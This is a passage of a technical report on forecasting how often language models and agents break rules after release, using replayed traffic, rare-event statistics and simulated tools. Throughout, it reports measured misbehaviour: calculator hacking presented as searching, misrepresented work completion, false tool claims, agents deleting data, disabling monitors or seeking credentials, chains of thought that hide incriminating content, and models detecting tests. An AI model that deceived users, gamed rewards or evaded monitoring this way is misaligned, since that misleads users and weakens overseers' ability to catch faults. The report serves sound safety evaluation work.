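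These success rates cover only changes that turned out to be large, which a developer can't know before a release. The developer has only the forecast, and the published rates allow a rough check of how far to trust it. Across the nine categories, replay forecast a change of at least 1.5× 12 times. The direction was right in ten of these cases, and in seven the real change was also at least 1.5×. Both wrong forecasts were for GPT-5.2 and were falsely reassuring. In one, replay predicted that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter. A forecast of a large change is a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than the score of 12 out of 13 suggests.

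### Predicting the rates

Across all its forecasts, OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5×, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. Williams and colleagues, who reported the correlation of 0.91, did not set an error tolerance, but one can be applied afterwards to the rates they published for GPT-5.4. The rates below are theirs, per 100,000 replies, and the errors are calculated from those rates.

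| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Replay forecast | Error | Previous rate, GPT-5.2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 21× | 11.0 | 3.2× |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.5× | 0.9 | 5.1× |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 3.0× | 12.6 | 2.5× |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 2.5× | 267.7 | 1.2× |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 34.5 | 15.4 | 2.2× | 49.0 | 1.4× |
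| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 1.7× | 56.0 | 1.1× |
| Reinforced delusions or mania | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.7× | 3.5 | 1.5× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 1.6× | 7.2 | 1.7× |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 1.6× | 17.9 | 2.2× |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.5× | 5.1 | 1.4× |
| Claimed background work | 8.3 | 12.1 | 1.5× | 16.0 | 1.9× |
| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 1.4× | 244.0 | 1.0× |
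| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 1.3× | 45.0 | 2.6× |
| Stated belief that it is being tested | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.2× | 10.3 | 4.7× |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 1.2× | 88.7 | 1.2× |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 1.2× | 11.4 | 1.2× |
| Misrepresented completion of work | 259.1 | 281.2 | 1.1× | 256.0 | 1.0× |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 1.1× | 13.3 | 1.2× |
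| False statements about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 1.0× | 65.0 | 3.2× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 25.0 | 1.6× |

Replay is accurate to within a factor of two in 15 of the 20 categories, and the previous rate in 13. Only replay is that accurate in four categories, and only the previous rate in two. These six disagreements are too few to show that replay is better. Within a factor of three, the counts are 17 for replay and 16 for the previous rate. The typical error is also almost the same, with a geometric mean of 1.75× for replay and 1.80× for the previous rate. However, replay's worst error is about four times as large as the previous rate's, and all five of its failures at a factor of two are underestimates.

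The registered test used NLL, and its result depended on three categories. Replay did best on false statements about tools, which more than tripled after the release, as it had predicted. It beat the previous rate by 97 points per 100,000 replies in that category, but lost to it by 100 points on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking. Over all 20 categories, replay finished 65 points behind. It would have been 35 points ahead without fabricated facts, but it would be unfair to drop that category after seeing the result.

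OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published two days after the team first looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes, gives an independent reason to doubt the measurements of fabricated facts. OpenAI wrote there that its process for removing identifying details may cause the grader to wrongly flag some replies as fabrication, and that the effect might differ between models.

Replay did best in the categories whose rates changed most between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Its forecast was closer to the actual GPT-5.4 rate than the GPT-5.2 rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in their simulation, which matters most when a rate hardly changes.

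A developer could try to remove the bias by using only the relative change between models from the simulation. The simulated harassment rate fell 3%, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the uncorrected forecast of 36.5. But the correction makes the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, changing it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4. Over the nine categories with published figures for both models, the correction reduces the average error only from about 1.5× to 1.4×, so much of the bias evidently differs from one model to the next.

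### Separating environment error from traffic error

A replay forecast can fail because the simulated environment treats the candidate differently from production, or because people talk to the new model about different things than they did to the old one. Williams and colleagues separate these causes by comparing three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A, the forecast, in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic in the simulation;
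- B, in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own traffic, also in the simulation;
- C, GPT-5.4's real rate in production.

B and C use the same model and the same kind of traffic, so a gap between them comes from the environment. A and B use the same model and environment, so a gap between them comes from the traffic. The ratio of forecast to reality combines both gaps, A/C = (A/B) × (B/C). If old traffic doubles a rate and the simulated environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right. An accurate forecast for one release is therefore weak evidence that the next forecast will be accurate.

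The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The worst failure was calculator hacking, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Traffic can explain a factor of at most 2.5, so the environment must have lowered the forecast rate by a factor of at least eight.

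In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. For example, a model asked for the monthly payment on a loan might calculate it in the browser and then present the answer as something it had looked up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers intended. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They found that auditing simulated replies would have revealed it before the release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment.

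The audit's success with GPT-5.1 is encouraging, but it is a single case, tested in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. Discovering that a behaviour exists is also easier than measuring how often it occurs. GPT-5.2 showed the behaviour in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, which suggested that OpenAI had almost eliminated the problem, but the actual rate rose to triple that of GPT-5.2.

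Williams and colleagues suspect that the environment error came mainly from generating the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. The results of live tools are harder to reproduce, since web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay. Calculator hacking needs a browser, so a small difference in how the simulation provided the browser could plausibly have suppressed it, although the researchers do not show this.

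They regard it as good news that environment error dominates, because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. That is reasonable, but only another forecast, made with the repaired software and checked after a release, can show whether the repair worked. The GPT-5.5 system card contains a forecast, made by replaying GPT-5.4's traffic, that graders would flag about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies for possible harassment. OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" there and reports that its simulation of GPT-5.4 still differed from GPT-5.4's production data, sometimes significantly. The production data in the study end on 26 March 2026, before GPT-5.5 came out, so they cannot be used to test this forecast.

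A developer can check for environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own recent traffic, which should reproduce its known production rates. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate of 37.6, against a real rate of 56.0, is the kind of discrepancy this check can detect. The check cannot detect an error that affects only the candidate model.

### How long a forecast holds

Williams and colleagues also tracked the weekly violation rates of earlier GPT-5 models. In the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. The change of model mattered more only in the categories whose rates moved most.

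This variation came partly from users, whose requests change with the season and the news, and partly from OpenAI, which changed the models' standing instructions and other settings while they were in use. The study cannot separate these causes. In the rarest categories, some of the weekly variation is also due to chance, because a single week contains few violations.

The GPT-5.4 forecast covered only two weeks, and the study does not test how quickly it became outdated. The weekly variation suggests that a forecast that was accurate for those two weeks could be very inaccurate two months later, even if the model stayed the same. For the kitchen shop's refund agent, a forecast made from October's conversations might be wrong for the Christmas returns, and any edit to the agent's instructions would be a reason to run the replay again.

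More recent conversations should help. The researchers drew their prefixes from a long period to cover a wide range of uses. Their sample of GPT-5.2 traffic ended on 31 January, 40 days before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began, and they now think the most recent traffic might have been better. The possible gain is limited, however, because differences in traffic never accounted for an error of more than about 2.5×.

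### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, in which volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error against production was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given violation were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

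The loss of accuracy is small given that the conversations were two to three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a wider version of the test with five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never done so. This suggests that replaying old conversations can reveal a new model's behaviors even when those conversations contain no sign of them.

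The individual forecasts were much less precise. Their correlation with production rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within 1.04 orders of magnitude, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 was compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. WildChat conversations are also short and simple. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

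The forecasts were worst in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agents' work, such as making false statements about tools and misrepresenting whether work was finished. They report that errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6× across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among these six. The two figures cannot be the same kind of average, and a few extreme misses probably account for the larger one.

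Companies rarely publish their models' chains of thought, which is another obstacle for outsiders. In the test by Williams and colleagues, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1× when the grader could not read the chains of thought, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect varied by category. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

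They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Neither ranking has been checked against production rates for the other companies' models, so the agreement shows only that two artificial tests give similar results, which may be because generally better models do well on both. Williams and colleagues have asked other laboratories to check public data against their own traffic.

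### From chat replies to agents

The rates in this study are per reply, whereas an operator usually wants to know how many runs will contain a violation. If an agent breaks a rule in 20 of every 100,000 replies and a run contains ten replies, about 200 of every 100,000 runs will contain a violation, assuming violations occur independently. If they cluster in a few difficult runs, the number will be lower. Replaying single replies can't distinguish these cases.

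The prefixes also contain the old model's replies. Suppose the shop's old refund agent always checked the customer's identity in its first reply. Most prefixes taken from later turns would show a customer who had already passed the check. A candidate that tends to skip the check would have few chances to skip it, so the forecast would be too low. In real use, the candidate would write every reply itself, and its early mistakes would affect later turns. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such effects. They found in preliminary chat experiments that extra turns did not help, but in chat a mistake in one reply does not usually change a database that the next reply relies on.

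The 20 categories only partly match the rules that companies give to agents. False statements about tools and misrepresented completion of work matter for almost any agent, but no category covers refunds above a limit, access to the wrong customer's account or actions that need a manager's approval. A company would have to write and validate graders for its own rules, and would need a large store of past conversations to find violations as rare as these. OpenAI has extended replay to its internal coding agents by simulating their tools, but the chat forecasts don't measure how accurate that version is.

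Acting on a forecast can also make it harder to check. OpenAI reports that replay results have already informed its safety measures and release decisions. If a simulation predicts a sharp rise in some violation and the developer retrains the model before release, nobody finds out whether the rise would have happened. The developer can then compare forecasts with production mostly for models that looked acceptable in simulation, and accurate forecasts for those models are weak evidence that an alarming forecast is accurate.

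## Violations too rare for a simulation to show

All 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracked in its GPT-5.4 study occurred at least twice per 100,000 replies. An agent may break some rules far less often, and a single violation, such as sending one customer's bank details to another, can still be serious. A simulation of ordinary size will probably contain no such violation, even if production contains many.

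### What a count of zero proves

Suppose the kitchen shop runs its refund agent 100,000 times in simulation and never sees it refund the wrong person. If the true rate of wrongful refunds is p, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N, which is 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians use 3/N as the upper 95% bound on the rate after a count of zero and call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided they have more than 30 patients. For the shop, the bound is 3 per 100,000, so its clean simulation is compatible with up to 300 wrongful refunds in ten million production runs.

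A violation that occurs once in a million runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 simulated runs. In ten million production runs, the shop should expect about ten cases and has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing none. The shop would need three million clean runs to lower the upper bound to one in a million. Those runs would cost about $227,000 at the earlier example's average of 7.56 cents each.

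The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, that they contain the same mix of requests as production and that the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches only half of all violations, the bound doubles. Dependence between runs can raise it further. If the 100,000 runs come from 1,000 customer scripts, and each script either always triggers the violation or never does, the shop has only 1,000 independent observations, and the bound rises from 3 per 100,000 to 3 per 1,000.

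### The threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues calculated a frequency above which they expected no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They based it on the size of their production sample, about 700,000, and assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times and that there would be at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any new kind above that frequency.

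Dividing the 5% among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the lowest rate θ at which fewer than ten cases would appear no more than 0.5% of the time:

P[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.005

This requires an expected count of about 20, so θ is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The rule of three gives 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, because it requires only one case to appear and covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

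The calculation holds only if the auditor notices every kind of misbehaviour that appears ten or more times, without being told what to look for. If the auditor recognises only half the cases and still needs ten to see a pattern, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If a kind of misbehaviour leaves no sign that the auditor can recognise, a larger sample will not help. The audit found calculator hacking, but this is weak evidence that it would notice a behaviour with only ten cases, because at GPT-5.2's rate 700,000 replies would contain about 77 cases of calculator hacking.

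The threshold also applies to an audit of production after release. For a replay of 200,000 conversations before release, the same calculation gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000. Even 2.9 per 100,000 is high for a very large service, because it means more than 28,000 cases in a billion replies.

### Sampling risky cases more heavily

A developer can find more violations with the same number of runs by choosing risky cases more often than they occur in production, then giving each one less weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of case x in production and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated violation rate from k test runs is

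(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · hᵢ

where hᵢ is 1 if run i contains a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of the shop's customers give a wrong postcode, and the agent wrongly refunds one in 1,000 of them but never anyone else. The overall rate is 1 per 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no violation. If the shop instead gives half of its 10,000 simulated customers a wrong postcode, it should see about five violations. Each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a violation, so the estimated rate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, the correct 1 per 100,000. Estimating the rate to within a factor of two takes about eight violations, which requires about 16,000 runs with this method and 800,000 with plain sampling.

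The method works badly when the developer is wrong about where the risk lies. Suppose the agent also makes one wrongful refund per 100,000 customers who give the right postcode, so that the true overall rate is about 2 per 100,000. There is a 95% chance that the 5,000 test runs with a correct postcode contain no violation, and the estimate will then typically be half the true rate. If one appears, its weight is 0.99/0.5, or almost 2, and it raises the estimate to about 21 per 100,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the resulting weights can make the estimate collapse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. The method is more dependable for less extreme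 rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models that fail on roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of inputs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's replies instead of its inputs. They estimate how often the model would give a harmful reply if it received the same request many times. To get more harmful replies, they sample from an altered, unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find a direction in that activity associated with refusing, and partly remove it. They weight each reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability under the version that produced it. Anyone with the model's parameters can calculate both probabilities. To keep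 the two versions similar, the researchers can blend their token probabilities or let the original model take over after the first few tokens.

One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Importance sampling matched the rates from these 10,000 attempts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

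The accuracy of Angell and colleagues' much smaller estimates is unknown. They left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary attempts produced no harmful reply, and by the rule of three such a request could still have a harmful reply rate of up to 3 in 10,000. Yet they report a probability of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, which is too small to check with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

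A precise estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to the risk from similar ones. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one rewording of the question it was 19%. The researchers therefore also used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and probably contained other rewordings of the same questions.

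Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that do not reason before answering. For longer conversations, they propose multiplying the weights of all the replies, which could make the estimate unstable. A conversation of ten replies would have a weight of 1/1,024 if the altered model is twice as likely as the original to write each reply, and 1,024 if it is half as likely. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written replies that look likely to end in a failure.

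### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. This measure also identifies requests that come close to causing a violation without causing one. The paper then uses the riskiest requests in a small sample to forecast how risky the worst request in a much larger deployment will be.

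The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ will often follow a straight line, aψ + b. They fit this line and, for a deployment of n requests, extend it to the point where the share is 1/n. The score at that point, −(ln n + b)/a, is the forecast, which they convert back into a probability.

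Suppose the shop tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% have at least a 0.1% chance of causing a wrongful refund, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. From the first group to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line stays straight, −ln p falls by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. At 100,000 requests it is about 2.05, so the worst request should have about a 13% chance of causing a wrongful refund, even though every request in the test had only a small chance.

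Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each subject. They extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, for instance from 100 requests to 90,000. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The average errors below are theirs, converted from logarithmic to multiplicative form.

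| Forecast | Requests in the small sample | Average error | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 100–1,000 | 47× | 235× |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 100–1,000 | 6× | 4,500× |
| Chance of at least one violation in a deployment | 1,000 | 19× | 330× |

The method clearly beats its baseline, but these errors are too large if forecasts must be accurate to within a factor of two or three. Forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. If the 72% and the 47× are for the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 2,500. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

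In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, because measuring a small elicitation probability by repetition takes thousands of replies per request. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst request was only about 1.5×, partly because many of the probabilities were large, which leaves little room for a large multiplicative error. The estimates of Angell and colleagues could replace the single-sentence calculation and would take less computation than plain repetition.

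In all these tests, the "deployment" was another set of requests from the same source as the small sample. Jones and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with production or study what happens when users ask for different things.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user messages from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

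Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight and the small sample contains the kinds of input that will be riskiest in deployment. Suppose one in 10,000 of the shop's customers pastes in a forged message from a manager that approves a refund. A sample of 1,000 requests would have a 90% chance of containing no such messages, but ten million production runs would contain about 1,000 of them. If the sample contained none, the line would describe only the other requests, and the forecast could be far too low. They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

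### Tools and uses missing from the data

Both methods need examples of situations where the agent might fail. Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a new tool for changing delivery addresses. A thief could now ask the agent to redirect someone else's parcel. The shop's old conversations may contain no such requests, because the old agent could not change an address. Reweighting can't increase the share of a request that never appears in the sample, and a line fitted to refund requests can't predict how the agent will handle requests to redirect parcels. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replay has the same limit when a new model has abilities that old conversations do not bring out, even if risky conversations are sampled more heavily.

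The shop can invent address-change requests to test whether the agent can be tricked, but to estimate how often this will happen in production, it would also need to know how often thieves will try and what they will write. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extremely long replies by multiplying the chances of passing successively higher limits, using as few as 200 test prompts. The estimates depend on the choice of prompts, which come from a mathematical procedure that uses another language model's vocabulary, and they change substantially when that other model changes. The paper therefore advises using the probabilities to compare models, not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

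## Simulated tools, and agents that can tell a test from real use

A chat reply depends mostly on earlier messages, which a developer can store and replay. An agent's next step also depends on the current state of other systems, such as files, database rows or account permissions. Williams and colleagues note that a typical run of a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change that state. In practice, the developer often can't rebuild all of it as it was during the original run. The developer could connect the candidate to the live systems instead, but the candidate might then delete real data or leak real secrets, which is the kind of harm the developer wants to forecast.

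A tool simulator avoids that danger by making up what the tools return, so the violation rate in the simulation depends partly on those results. Those results may also look odd enough for the agent to conclude that it is in a test, and it may then behave differently.

### One tool call through a simulator

Suppose the kitchen shop replays the complaint about the cracked kettle with a candidate refund agent. The candidate calls the order tool with the order number. The testing software intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's database and sends it to a second language model, along with a description of the tool and the run so far. The second model writes a result in the tool's usual format, with a price of $64 and a delivery date six days ago. The testing software returns this result to the candidate as if it had come from the database.

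When the candidate agent makes a tool call that the old agent also made, the simulator can copy the recorded result. But if the candidate checks the payment system for the customer's earlier refunds, which the old agent never did, the simulator has to invent the answer. If it reports no earlier refunds, the candidate issues the refund and breaks no rule. If it reports that the shop refunded the same purchase yesterday, the candidate might wrongly refund it again. The violation rate over thousands of runs therefore depends on how often the simulator invents situations in which the candidate can break a rule.

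Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published an early version of this method in 2024, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. They used a language model to simulate the agent's tools in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software that might do damage. One plausible situation in which the agent misbehaves is enough to identify a risk. Forecasting is harder because the simulator also has to produce each situation about as often as it occurs in production.

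### Four aids for the simulator

Williams and colleagues tried to make simulated tool results realistic enough for forecasting. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with the Codex coding agent, powered by GPT-5.4, sampled at random from the runs for which OpenAI still had the complete code. GPT-5.5 then redid the last turn of each run, including its tool calls, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses.

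The researchers gave the simulator four aids, one of which was the original run by GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.5 made the same call, the simulator could return the same result, and for a similar call it could adapt the old one. The simulator could also reproduce failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original run helps less when GPT-5.5 takes a very different path.

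The simulator also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the original conversation, in a container (an isolated environment for running software). When GPT-5.5 issued a command that needed nothing outside the container, such as running the project's tests, the simulator could execute it and return the actual output. For other calls, it could search tool calls and results from other conversations to see what each tool's output normally looks like. It also had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a request would probably have returned but could not change anything.

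The simulator still invents responses to commands that would change an outside service. This can affect forecasts of violations, because the simulator may approve a command that the real service would have blocked. The agent then never meets a restriction it might have tried to get around, and getting around such restrictions is one of the main kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI looks for in coding agents.

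To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model the shared start of each conversation and two versions of the last turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge, a copy of GPT-5.4 with its own instructions, had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid tested separately appeared to help, and the gains appeared to add up. The researchers also improved the simulator's and judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds.

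### Why a realism score near 50% does not show equal violation rates

Serious violations hardly affect the score because most runs contain none. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 real runs contain one, that no simulated runs do, and that the two sets are otherwise indistinguishable. A judge that noticed all ten differences and guessed everywhere else would still choose the simulated run as the real one 49.995% of the time, almost the perfect score of 50%. Even with 120,000 comparisons, chance alone can move the score by about 0.3 percentage points, far more than the 0.005 points the simulation loses by missing every violation.

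The average can also hide poor realism in the runs that matter most. New kinds of violation are most likely when the candidate does something the old agent did not do, and the simulator has the least information about those runs. The average could still be high if the candidate repeats the old agent's calls in many other runs.

A score near 50% may also mean only that the judge is weak. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the results, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. OpenAI later used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge. The simulated run then won 42% of comparisons when the candidate was GPT-5.6 Sol itself (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and 42.6% when it was GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The simulator may have been less realistic for these models, or the newer judge may have been better at spotting the same flaws.

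A low score also doesn't prove that the simulated violation rates are wrong. The real and simulated turns usually come from different models, and the judge might tell them apart by features that don't affect rule-breaking, such as a model's style or an unusual date format.

### Comparing simulated and real violation rates

OpenAI made a more direct check by having GPT-5.4 redo its own coding runs with simulated tools, which isolates environment error, as in the chat study. OpenAI reports that the rates matched "just about, within error bars" but shows them only in a chart. This is good evidence that the simulation had no very large bias in the common categories, but much weaker evidence for rare categories, where the error bars are wide.

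Forecasting a new model's behaviour is a harder test. The GPT-5.5 system card, which OpenAI published in April 2026, includes a simulation of the model's use as a coding agent inside OpenAI. A monitoring model read the agent's actions and reasoning and rated the misbehaviour in each final turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 reached severity 3 in 0.01% of runs. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse in several categories, nearly always at low severity. For example, it more often started changing code when the user had only asked a question.

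A rate of 0.01% would be about 12 cases if the simulation covered all 120,000 runs, so the two models could show equal rates even if their true rates differed by a factor of two. The result also depends on the monitor. In a test on 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severity 3, the monitor rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, to imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, the monitor rated less than half of the severity 3 cases as 3 or higher.

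The parts of the GPT-5.6 card that deal with simulation do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later use as a coding agent. For the chat forecasts, OpenAI writes that the simulation had changed too much since April for a fair comparison. The card does report the check in which a model replays its own chat traffic. The median error for GPT-5.5 was 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

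The closest thing to a production check on coding agents is OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol's real use inside the company. The simulation suggested that Sol would reach severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and the monitoring found "increases of similar magnitude". This supports the simulation's direction and, roughly, the size of the change. However, OpenAI does not give the predicted or observed increase in the text, and some of the replayed runs came from employees' use of an earlier version of Sol, so the forecast was not based entirely on the old model's traffic.

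OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and Sol, using the same starting points. The monitor flagged severity 3 or higher in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 30% and 69%. Flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were more common with Astra than with Sol.

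Part of the reduction could come from a change in how Astra reasons. The monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's contain less incriminating information than Sol's. If Astra broke a rule without mentioning it, the monitor might miss a violation it would have caught with Sol. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that many of the most destructive actions are recognisable without the reasoning, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

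These coding simulations mainly compare two models. They don't establish that a predicted rate of 0.063% will match Astra's production rate within a stated tolerance. OpenAI has changed its severity levels and categories between cards, so a reader cannot combine the figures into one series. OpenAI also doesn't treat the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people use the agent for different work.

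### How recognisable tests are

Even if the simulated tools were perfect, an agent might recognise a test from the task itself. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real conversations, simulated conversations and traditional tests, which included mathematics problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception.

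They used three measures. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished run and classified it as a test or real use. Second, a monitor looked for statements in the chain of thought that the model was undergoing an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. The third measure was metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

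| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the run as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures. On the first, the rates were 5.1% for replay and 5.4% for real use. Traditional tests were easy to recognise mainly because of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations that the separate copy mistook for tests were often from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

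Replay had favourable conditions here. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style, whereas a candidate model has to continue from an older model's replies. The conversations were also ordinary ChatGPT conversations and did not use the tool simulator OpenAI built for coding.

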